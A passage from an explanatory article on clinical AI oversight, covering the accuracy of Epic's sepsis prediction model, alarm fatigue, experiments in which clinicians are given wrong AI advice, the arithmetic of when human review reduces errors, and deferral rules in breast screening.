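| Only those before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (blood lactate rises when organs are short of oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's scores from before the order predicted sepsis no better than chance.

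Some of this fall occurred because a record holds less information early in a stay. To separate this effect from that of the hints, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The hints therefore explain part of the drop in Epic's model, and the thin early records probably explain much of the rest.

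### What the redesign left

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a more flexible method and can be retrained on each hospital's own records. It defines sepsis using Sepsis-3, an international definition, instead of billing codes. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis when doctors have ordered a culture and antibiotics and an organ failure score has risen by at least two points.

The new version outperformed the old one in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested both on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version, up from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, about twice the share for the old one. As of August 2025, however, more than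 100 health care organisations were still using the old version, while 95 were using the new one.

The new version also depends less on clinicians' suspicions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, repeated Kamran's test on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, where the software ran without anyone seeing its scores. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they excluded scores recorded after the first order for a blood culture or antibiotics. Excluding all scores after the first lactate test lowered it to 0.75. The near-chance result of 2024 was therefore mostly due to flaws in the first version rather than limits in the data. The comparison somewhat overstates the new version's performance, because two thirds of these encounters were emergency visits that ended with the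 patient going home, and such patients are easy to rank as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 even when all scores were included.

Better design has not removed the overlap between patients who are developing sepsis and those who are not. Dutta and colleagues measured how well each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours and found an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal blood pressure, breathing or laboratory results, so a patient who is becoming septic looks much like the others. Singh describes the same difficulty at the bedside, saying that one can be sure about sepsis afterwards, but "when it's unfolding, it's often unclear".

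The definition of sepsis is a separate problem that a larger data set will not solve either. In the same 198,494 encounters, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance, and 2,366 under the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals. The same alarm can therefore be correct under one definition and false under another. The definitions also differ on when sepsis begins. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The new version's median warning at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before onset, which is often too late by those clinicians' judgement.

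Some of the error left in the second version may not be intrinsic. Wong and colleagues note that several rival systems have higher reported accuracy, and programs that also read doctors' and nurses' notes may find signs of infection that are missing from the current inputs.

### Moving the threshold

Epic correctly said in 2021 that each hospital must set its threshold "to balance false negatives against false positives". As in the blood-test example, a lower threshold means fewer missed cases and more false alarms. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error, because it does not change how the software ranks the patients.

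The results from Mass General Brigham show the rate of exchange. The counts below follow from the percentages that Dutta and colleagues report for Sepsis-3:

| Threshold | Sepsis cases found | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms | Patients examined per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (a score of 9) | 4,800 | 1,000 | 37,000 | 9 |
| Higher (set to find 60% of cases) | 3,500 | 2,300 | 14,000 | 5 |

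The lower threshold finds about 1,300 more cases and produces about 23,000 more false alarms, or roughly 18 for each extra case. The lower threshold is worth choosing only if finding one more case prevents at least 18 times as much harm as a false alarm causes. That is quite possible, since sepsis kills and many false alarms take only a few minutes at the bedside, though some lead to unneeded antibiotics. But finding a case prevents harm only if staff had not already noticed it. If they had noticed half of the extra cases, there would be roughly 36 more false alarms for each extra case that staff had missed.

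The only way to reduce both missed cases and false alarms is to rank patients' risk more accurately. The second version did this, roughly doubling the share of alarms that were true at the same sensitivity. No single threshold suits every hospital. The four health systems in the 2026 validation needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 to catch 60% of cases.

### Alarms that staff stop answering

These counts treat each patient as one alarm, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system both ways, using the second version without local retraining. There were six false alarms for every true one when counted by patient (AUC 0.86), and 24 when counted by individual prediction (AUC 0.62). The per-patient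 method uses each patient's highest score, taken from the whole stay for patients without sepsis but only from the eight hours before onset for patients with it. Counting by prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences on a shift. Wong and colleagues similarly found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms to catch one case that began within 12 hours.

People who keep answering false alarms start to ignore alarms in general, which hospitals call *alarm fatigue*. According to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*, the first version sent so many alarms that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned the software off. A doctor at the hospital with the pop-up window told CAP Today that staff were responding to perhaps 50% to 60% of alarms within half an hour. If staff act on half of all alarms, and are as likely to act on a false alarm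 as a true one, then with a system that flags 60% of sepsis cases, they act on alarms for only 30% of cases.

Many hospitals therefore mute the alarm for some hours after it goes off. Muting makes the ward quieter but creates a new risk. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later became septic had often set off a false alarm early on, and the mute then suppressed the later, correct alarm. These patients are still better off than those who never set off an alarm, because staff have at least looked at them once. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to look for side effects like this, but the hospital usually adds the mute after the product is in use.

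### Patients who never set off an alarm

If the Michigan staff had answered every alarm at once and judged each one correctly, they would have dismissed all 6,128 false alarms and treated the 183 flagged septic patients who were not getting antibiotics in time. The alarms would still not have led them to the 1,709 septic patients whom the software missed. About 60% of those patients received timely antibiotics anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation. The remaining 680 or so did not, and that is nearly four times the number of patients the alarms could have helped.

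Clinician review protects patients against the software's false alarms but not against the cases it misses. A clinician at the bedside has reason to doubt a false alarm, but a missed case produces no alert for anyone to question. A manufacturer or hospital that lists "a clinician reviews every alert" as a risk control should count it only as protection against unnecessary treatment, not against missed sepsis.

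When the software misses a case of sepsis, the patient is not necessarily worse off than under usual care, because staff still make their rounds. The patient is worse off if staff take the absence of an alarm as reassurance, a form of automation bias, or if false alarms draw them away from patients who have not set one off. Kamran and colleagues raise both possibilities but measured neither. The validation studies can't settle the question, and they also undercount missed cases. Sepsis-3 requires an order for a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is counted as healthy, and the lack of an alarm is counted as correct.

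Staff could check the unflagged patients too, but as the software improves, they would have to examine more patients to find each missed case. In the 2021 Michigan data, one unflagged patient in 18 had sepsis. With the second version at its low threshold in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, the figure is about one in 150. Few wards could examine 150 apparently well patients to find one with sepsis. It would take less work to keep nurses' existing checks, such as regular measurement of pulse, breathing and blood pressure, on a schedule that does not depend on the score.

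### Whether the alarms have saved lives

A sepsis alarm's accuracy matters less than whether it reduces deaths, but few studies have measured its effect on patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of its 11 studies measured patient outcomes after an alarm went into use.

Epic cites a study from Prisma Health in South Carolina, where the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the hospitals switched on the first version's alarms. Dutta and colleagues doubt this result, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases. If 15 of 100 known sepsis patients die, the death rate is 15%. If the hospital then diagnoses 50 more patients with milder sepsis who would have survived anyway, the rate drops to 10%, even though the same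 15 patients die.

Two rival systems have better evidence. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alarms clinicians acted on within three hours than among those whose alarms went unaddressed. But nobody assigned patients to a fast or slow response, and doctors may respond fastest to the clearest cases, which could be the easiest to treat. The comparison also included only patients the system had flagged, so it doesn't cover those it missed. The other system, COMPOSER, alerts emergency department nurses. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after COMPOSER was introduced. That comparison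 is again between an earlier and a later period, so other changes in care could have contributed.

Randomised trials avoid these problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, describes two, but neither showed a reduction in deaths. In a Thai hospital, an alarm raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, although the median wait fell by only four minutes.

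The other trial tested Epic's own alarm in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland, and is the best evidence in the alarm's favour. The 285 sepsis patients in the alarm group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours for the 313 who got standard care. Over the following 28 days, the alarm group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 for the standard-care group. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, adds that the study found no increase in harmful treatment such as excess antibiotics or fluids. A model with poor accuracy can evidently still help when a hospital organises the response well. At MetroHealth the alarm also went automatically to a pharmacist, so a second person knew that the patient might need antibiotics. The trial tested the alarm and the pharmacist together, so its result does not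 apply to a hospital that installs only the pop-up.

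## Experiments in which clinicians are given wrong AI advice

Reviewing sepsis alarms prevents unnecessary treatment only if clinicians recognise the false ones, and the alarm's validation studies did not measure how often they do. Researchers have measured this for other systems, mostly by giving clinicians cases with known answers, supplying wrong AI advice for some of them, and counting how often the clinicians accept it. Most of these experiments use written cases or old scans, so they put no patient at risk and do not reproduce the time pressure of clinical work.

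### Wrong readings of X-rays and scans

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI predictions and six with them. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a systematically biased one.

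Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If a hospital's model behaved like the biased one in a fifth of cases and like the ordinary one in the rest, the losses would cancel the gains (11.3 × 0.2 and 2.9 × 0.8 both come to about 2.3 points). If it behaved like the biased one more often than that, the clinicians would be more accurate without it.

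About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which marked the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points with explanations and 11.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the markings plainly showed the biased models using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This weakens the case for the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check, because seeing the faulty reasoning hardly helped these clinicians.

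Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below follows from the two before it, since 28 of the 40 suggestions were right:

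| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, so the radiologists' review made the ratings worse in two of the groups and barely better in the third. These figures probably exaggerate the damage, because a radiologist who chose the neighbouring category was counted as wrong even when the patient's care would have been much the same. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also points out that no real AI system produced the suggestions, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

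*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with prompts from a commercial AI tool. The tool had missed 14 cancers. The typical reader found 71% of these when reading alone and 39% when using the tool. An eye-tracker recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these scans when readers had the tool, which suggests that they searched less where it had found nothing.

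The readers did better with the tool on the 14 healthy scans that it wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. This fits the sepsis alarm, where review offers some protection against false alarms and little against missed cases. However, every reader did the rounds in the same order, and they may have simply become less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round. That would also explain why they found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women.

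According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers advise vendors to set thresholds that miss as few cancers as possible without adding prompts. It is hard to do both with a given model, since lowering the threshold to miss fewer cancers generally produces more prompts. The researchers want to avoid extra prompts because scans with four or more took 34 seconds to read, while scans with none took 25.

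Less experienced readers may find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study with nine readers and 20 brain scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only seven when they were shown false AI findings. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. A hospital that counts a doctor's review as a risk control would therefore need to specify how experienced the doctor must be.

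### Wrong text and wrong diagnoses from language models

Doctors also review text drafted by language models, and more than 100 US health systems use such drafts to answer patients' messages. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested how well 20 primary care physicians edit them. Each physician received 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

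In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error. Only five caught the error involving ketoacidosis, and one physician corrected all four drafts. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the wrong drafts, so their review cut the share of wrong messages from 22% to about 15%. Between 35% and 45% sent each wrong draft unchanged, so at least a fifth edited it but left the error in. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts.

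Doctors caught more errors in a trial with real patients. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 medRxiv preprint on the trial. Researchers at a children's emergency department randomly assigned 153 children to have a discharge summary that staff assembled from standard templates or one that a language model drafted and a doctor checked. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of whom had AI drafts.

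The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that nothing in the child's record supported, but corrected only six of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. A doctor who has just examined the child easily notices an invented symptom, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation reads like ordinary medical prose, and she has to check the original shorthand to catch it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes the same general tendency for people to defer more to outputs that are harder to verify.

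The doctors therefore missed twenty errors, yet the assessors found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the final records. Families understood both kinds of summary equally well. Yesil writes that the safety net "has holes". That is fair for abbreviations, but the remaining errors seem to have been minor. The trial was too small to settle this, since finding no serious errors in 58 summaries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

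Human review can do much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites research in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who was at the consultation knows roughly what the note should contain, so a misheard word stands out. According to the paper, omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

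*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training keeps physicians from following wrong AI advice. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

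Physicians who got only unaltered advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for those who got some wrong advice. The second group's figure includes three cases in which its advice was also unaltered. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, nearly 30 points below the first group. The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice. Still, 62% is far more than the third of wrong drafts that physicians corrected in the message study, perhaps because these physicians were making a diagnosis themselves rather than editing a draft. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether partly wrong advice was worse than none.

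Correction rates in these experiments range from about 20% to nearly 90%. They would probably be lower for errors that are intrinsic because patients who need different answers look alike in the data. Clinicians could in principle have recognised most of the errors above from the scan, the chart or medical knowledge, but only a reviewer with information the software lacks can tell which of its answers are wrong when patients look alike in the data. A clinician at the bedside may well have such information, which a written case cannot reproduce.

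### When review lowers the number of errors

Reviewers also change outputs that were right. Suppose that a share *e* of the outputs is wrong, and that reviewers correct a share *c* of the wrong ones and spoil a share *i* of the right ones. The share of outputs that are wrong after review is e × (1 − c) + i × (1 − e). This is lower than e only if

c × e > i × (1 − e).

The left side is the errors that review removes, and the right side is those it adds. The more accurate the software, the fewer wrong outputs there are to correct and the more right ones there are to spoil:

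| Outputs wrong before review (e) | c must be more than | Highest tolerable i if reviewers correct a third of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times i | 14% |
| 10% | 9 times i | 3.7% |
| 1% | 99 times i | 0.3% |

A reviewer might correct a third of the software's wrong outputs and make 2% of its right ones wrong. If the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, she removes 33 errors and adds 18, lowering the total to 85. If a better version is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases and her rates stay the same, she removes three errors and adds 20, raising the total from 10 to 27.

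If a reviewer ignores the software and answers a yes-or-no question on her own judgement, and is right 90% of the time whether or not the software is right, her c is 90% and her i is 10%. She breaks even when the software is also wrong 10% of the time. To improve on software that is more accurate than she is, she has to overrule it selectively, in the cases where she is more likely to be right. A reviewer with no extra information can't do this. She overrules right and wrong outputs equally often, so c equals i, and she adds more errors than she removes whenever the software is right more than half the time. The doctor in the blood-test example had no extra information, and raised the error rate from 25% to 30% by reversing one decision in ten at random.

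The condition counts all errors as equally harmful. If each error that review removes would have done ten times as much harm as each one it adds, c has to be only about ten times i for harm to fall at an error rate of 1%. So review could protect patients even if it increases the number of errors, provided reviewers are good at finding the dangerous ones. The evidence that they are is mixed. The errors that remained in the discharge summaries seem to have been minor, but in the message study, 15 of 20 physicians missed the child with ketoacidosis.

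A bigger gap in the evidence concerns i, how often reviewers spoil good output. Experiments with planted errors are designed to measure c, and few of them report i. The radiologists in Dratsch's study gave the wrong category in 18% to 20% of cases where the suggestion was right, although some of that is ordinary disagreement about the scale. A study of emergency discharge notes at a South Korean hospital, published in JAMA Network Open and summarised by the urgent care journal JUCM, compared language-model drafts with the versions that physicians had edited. On a five-point scale, completeness fell from 4.34 to 4.23 after editing. The edited drafts were still more complete than usual care, since notes that the physicians wrote by hand scored 4.03. A completeness score can't show whether the physicians cut anything that mattered.

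### Whether correction will make better systems worse

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026, relies on the same reasoning. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, they say, having humans correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030.

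Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the evidence cited by Emanuel and colleagues. Their main source is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Where the humans were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them, but where the AI was better, adding a human reduced its performance. Emanuel and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physician-AI teams did no better than AI alone. That result is weaker than their claim, because it doesn't show that physicians made the AI perform worse.

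They give two reasons for the pattern. The first is distrust of algorithms, which would raise i. About three quarters of the studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. The second is loss of skill through reliance on AI, as with the doctors who became worse at colonoscopy. This would lower c and might also raise i. It also makes usual care worse, which matters when the software is unavailable or the hospital withdraws it.

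A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* partly supports the same conclusion. Researchers gave 50 physicians up to six written cases, with or without access to a language model. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The trial shows that physicians failed to use good advice. Because they were consulting the model rather than checking its answers, it doesn't show that a required review would have made those answers worse.

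The break-even condition supports Emanuel and colleagues on one point, which is that review will eventually add more errors than it removes if the software keeps improving and reviewers go on working as they do now. How soon this happens depends on i, which hardly anyone has measured in a clinic. But reviewers may change how they work. A doctor who finds that the software is nearly always right may overrule it less, which lowers i, but she may also read it less carefully, which lowers c. Biro and colleagues suspected that this had happened to their physicians, since most of the drafts were fine. If a doctor ends up approving everything, i and c are both zero, so review neither adds nor removes errors but still takes up her time.

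Current systems are not always accurate enough for the argument to apply. One of the better examples in Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) used 461 real patients. The AI system gave optimal treatment recommendations in 77.1% of cases and physicians in 67.1%. If everything short of optimal counts as wrong, the system's error rate, e, is 22.9%, and the share of errors a doctor corrects, c, has to be only 3.4 times the share of good recommendations she spoils, i. A doctor who corrected a third of the weaker recommendations would reduce total errors as long as she spoiled fewer than one good recommendation in ten. This is possible even if she is ten points less accurate than the software, because she may be right in different cases.

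Most of the other evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. Google's AMIE system outscored physicians in 159 simulated consultations. Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A randomised trial of insulin dosing involved real patients, who reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI and more than 56 days with standard care. But adjusting insulin is a narrow task with a numerical target, so the trial provides little evidence about diagnosis.

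Two of the four writers have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai, OpenAI and other AI companies. These companies could gain if regulators stopped requiring a doctor. The writers' interests don't affect the arithmetic, but they are a reason to look more closely at the choice of studies.

The replies mostly do not dispute the arithmetic. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. Robert Wachter, whose book ranks AI-assisted physicians above AI alone, makes this point more carefully in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). He agrees that AI will eventually learn to make sense of a messy real case, but he thinks the article neglects what else physicians bring to a consultation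 and how much patients will go on valuing it. That may be a good reason to keep doctors, but it is not evidence that they catch the software's errors. The physician Vinay Prasad, by contrast, thought the article's central claim "absolutely possible" and was surprised that anyone disagreed.

Sumant Ranji raises a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Many of the studies score steps in care, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, and better scores on such measures have often not led to healthier patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, in which a language-model assistant improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect treatment failure. The same objection applies to most of the experiments on automation bias, which also score answers rather than patient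 outcomes. A trial comparing AI alone, AI with review, and usual care on patient outcomes would settle the dispute.

### Responsibility without protection

Critics in two other leading journals in 2026 also think that review fails, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026) argues that review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot be relied on to protect patients. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule with ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

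The endocrinologist has a strong incentive to go along with the tool. This lowers c, because she will accept some flags that she believes are wrong. It also lowers i, because she will overrule correct flags less often. For software with many false alarms, the first effect matters more, and patients have unnecessary biopsies as a result. The signature mainly affects who is responsible for the result, and does not make the software any safer here.

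In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in The Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call such oversight "symbolic rather than substantive", partly because of time pressure and automation bias. They add that a single reviewer is poorly placed to notice harm to particular groups of patients, as with the algorithm that used spending as a measure of health. In many low- and middle-income countries, they note, clinicians have too many patients for continuous review to be realistic. They want to move liability to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and to give communities the power to suspend harmful ones.

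Emanuel and colleagues worry that doctors will make good AI output worse, while the BMJ and Lancet critics worry that doctors will fail to catch bad output. The same doctor can do both, as the less experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment showed. Which does more harm depends on the software's accuracy, so a single review policy for all medical AI would be wrong for some of it.

Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, defend a human role on other grounds. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports their view that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because somebody has to weigh a patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome. This is a sensible view of who should choose between treatments when the patient's wishes matter, but it does not answer the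 BMJ's complaint, since a doctor can be responsible for an outcome she had no practical way to prevent.

### What makes review work better

In a commentary, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen set out four conditions that clinicians' review of AI output must meet to protect patients. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them as knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical means to intervene. Each is plausible, and a reviewer who lacks any of them is unlikely to correct many errors. However, the experimental evidence that meeting these conditions reduces errors is mainly for knowledge of the system.

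General knowledge about AI seems to do little by itself to stop physicians following wrong advice, since the physicians in Pakistan still did so after 20 hours of training. Information about the particular case has helped more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations either alone or with the model's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings from three other language models and showed them with a coloured traffic light. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Physicians who also saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

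A traffic light based on agreement between models can expose an error that one model makes and the others do not. But it may be green when the advice is wrong if all the models learned from similar text and share a mistake, or if nobody could determine the right answer from the data. A physician who trusts the light may then check less than she would have without it.

Studies conflict on whether explanations help clinicians resist wrong AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an Italian study, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases, and in 18% when they also saw heatmaps of the regions the model had relied on. Jabbour and colleagues found almost no benefit from similar markings on X-rays in a far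 larger group of general hospital clinicians. Pesapane's radiologists specialised in breast imaging and could perhaps interpret the markings better. They also saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, after reading the same scans twice.

Pesapane and colleagues suggest that radiologists should record their own reading before they see the AI's, but their results give this little support. When the AI's advice came second, the radiologists still changed a correct first reading to match wrong advice in 34% of cases, almost as often as they followed wrong advice when it came first. Recording the first reading is useful for another reason. If a hospital later learns the right answers, it can use these records to calculate c and i for its own staff.

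The experiments are less informative about the other three conditions. In the studies with written cases or old scans, clinicians could disagree with the AI without risking a lawsuit or a complaint about delay. Many still accepted the wrong advice, even though they had authority that doctors on a busy ward may lack. Giving doctors the right to overrule a system is therefore not enough to stop them from accepting its errors. These studies did not test whether more time would help, although the abbreviations in the discharge summaries suggest that it would help most where checking means going back to the source.

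Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, hold that oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish between checking each output as it appears and monitoring a system's results over days or weeks, which could lead a hospital to retrain or redesign the system. Monitoring is better suited to catching a wrongly chosen target or a badly served group of patients, because in these cases each output looks reasonable on its own. It also does not depend on how alert one doctor is.

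Hospitals seem to do little monitoring of clinical AI after launch, or at least they seldom report it. A review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use found none that described a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, though nearly all of the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing (Yesil, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, 2026). A hospital may monitor a system without writing about it in a paper, so Yesil goes too far in concluding that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. But without continued monitoring, a hospital cannot calculate the rate at which its clinicians correct the system's errors.

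## Breast screening: deciding which scans a human must read

With a deferral rule, clinicians do not have to check everything a hospital's software produces. Three recent studies of such rules in breast screening covered about 600,000 women. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either is suspicious or unsure, colleagues may discuss the scan before deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests. This is a lot of work to find a rare disease (about five cancers per 1,000 women in Sweden), and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

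*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that double reading also misses cancers, detecting only 70% to 72% of them in the German programme between 2011 and 2016. A deferral rule could therefore miss quite a few cancers and still be no worse than usual care.

### The price of passing a case on

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for a program that may decline to decide a case. The program should pass a case on when the expected loss from deciding it exceeds the loss from passing it on.

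In the blood-test example, the software's chance of error at a result x is the smaller of x and 1 − x. Suppose the doctor's examination is wrong 10% of the time, and we count the time it takes as 0.15 of an error. Passing a patient on then counts as 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 of an error. The software's chance of error is higher than that when x is between 0.25 and 0.75, so it should pass the middle half of patients to the doctor and decide the rest itself.

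The error rate on the cases it keeps is 12.5%, half of the original 25%. But the cases it passes on are the hard ones, and anyone who judged them from x alone would be wrong 37.5% of the time. The average of the two is still 25%. The last two columns show the overall error rate when the doctor sees only x, and when she also examines the patients passed to her:

| Results passed to the doctor | Error on cases the software keeps | Overall error, doctor sees only x | Overall error, doctor also examines |
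|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 (half of patients) | 12.5% | 25% | 11.25% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 (four in five) | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| All | n/a | 25% | 10% |

A company could truthfully advertise a 5% error rate "on the cases the software decides" even if no patient is better off. If the doctor has no better information than the software, she will make the errors it would have made on the cases it defers to her.

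If she does have better information, most of the benefit comes from examining the most uncertain cases. Among 1,000 patients, examining the middle 500 prevents about 138 errors, and examining the next 300 prevents about 22 more. Examining the last 200 adds errors, because the blood test is more reliable than she is at those extremes.

The range of scans that the software should pass to a human shifts when one kind of error is worse than the other. Let x be the probability that a patient has cancer. If a missed cancer does as much harm as four false alarms, the expected harm, measured in false alarms, is 4x for clearing her and 1 − x for flagging her. If passing her scan to a human counts as 0.4 on the same scale, the software should pass on scans with x between 0.1 and 0.6. It therefore needs more confidence to clear a patient (90%) than to flag one (60%).

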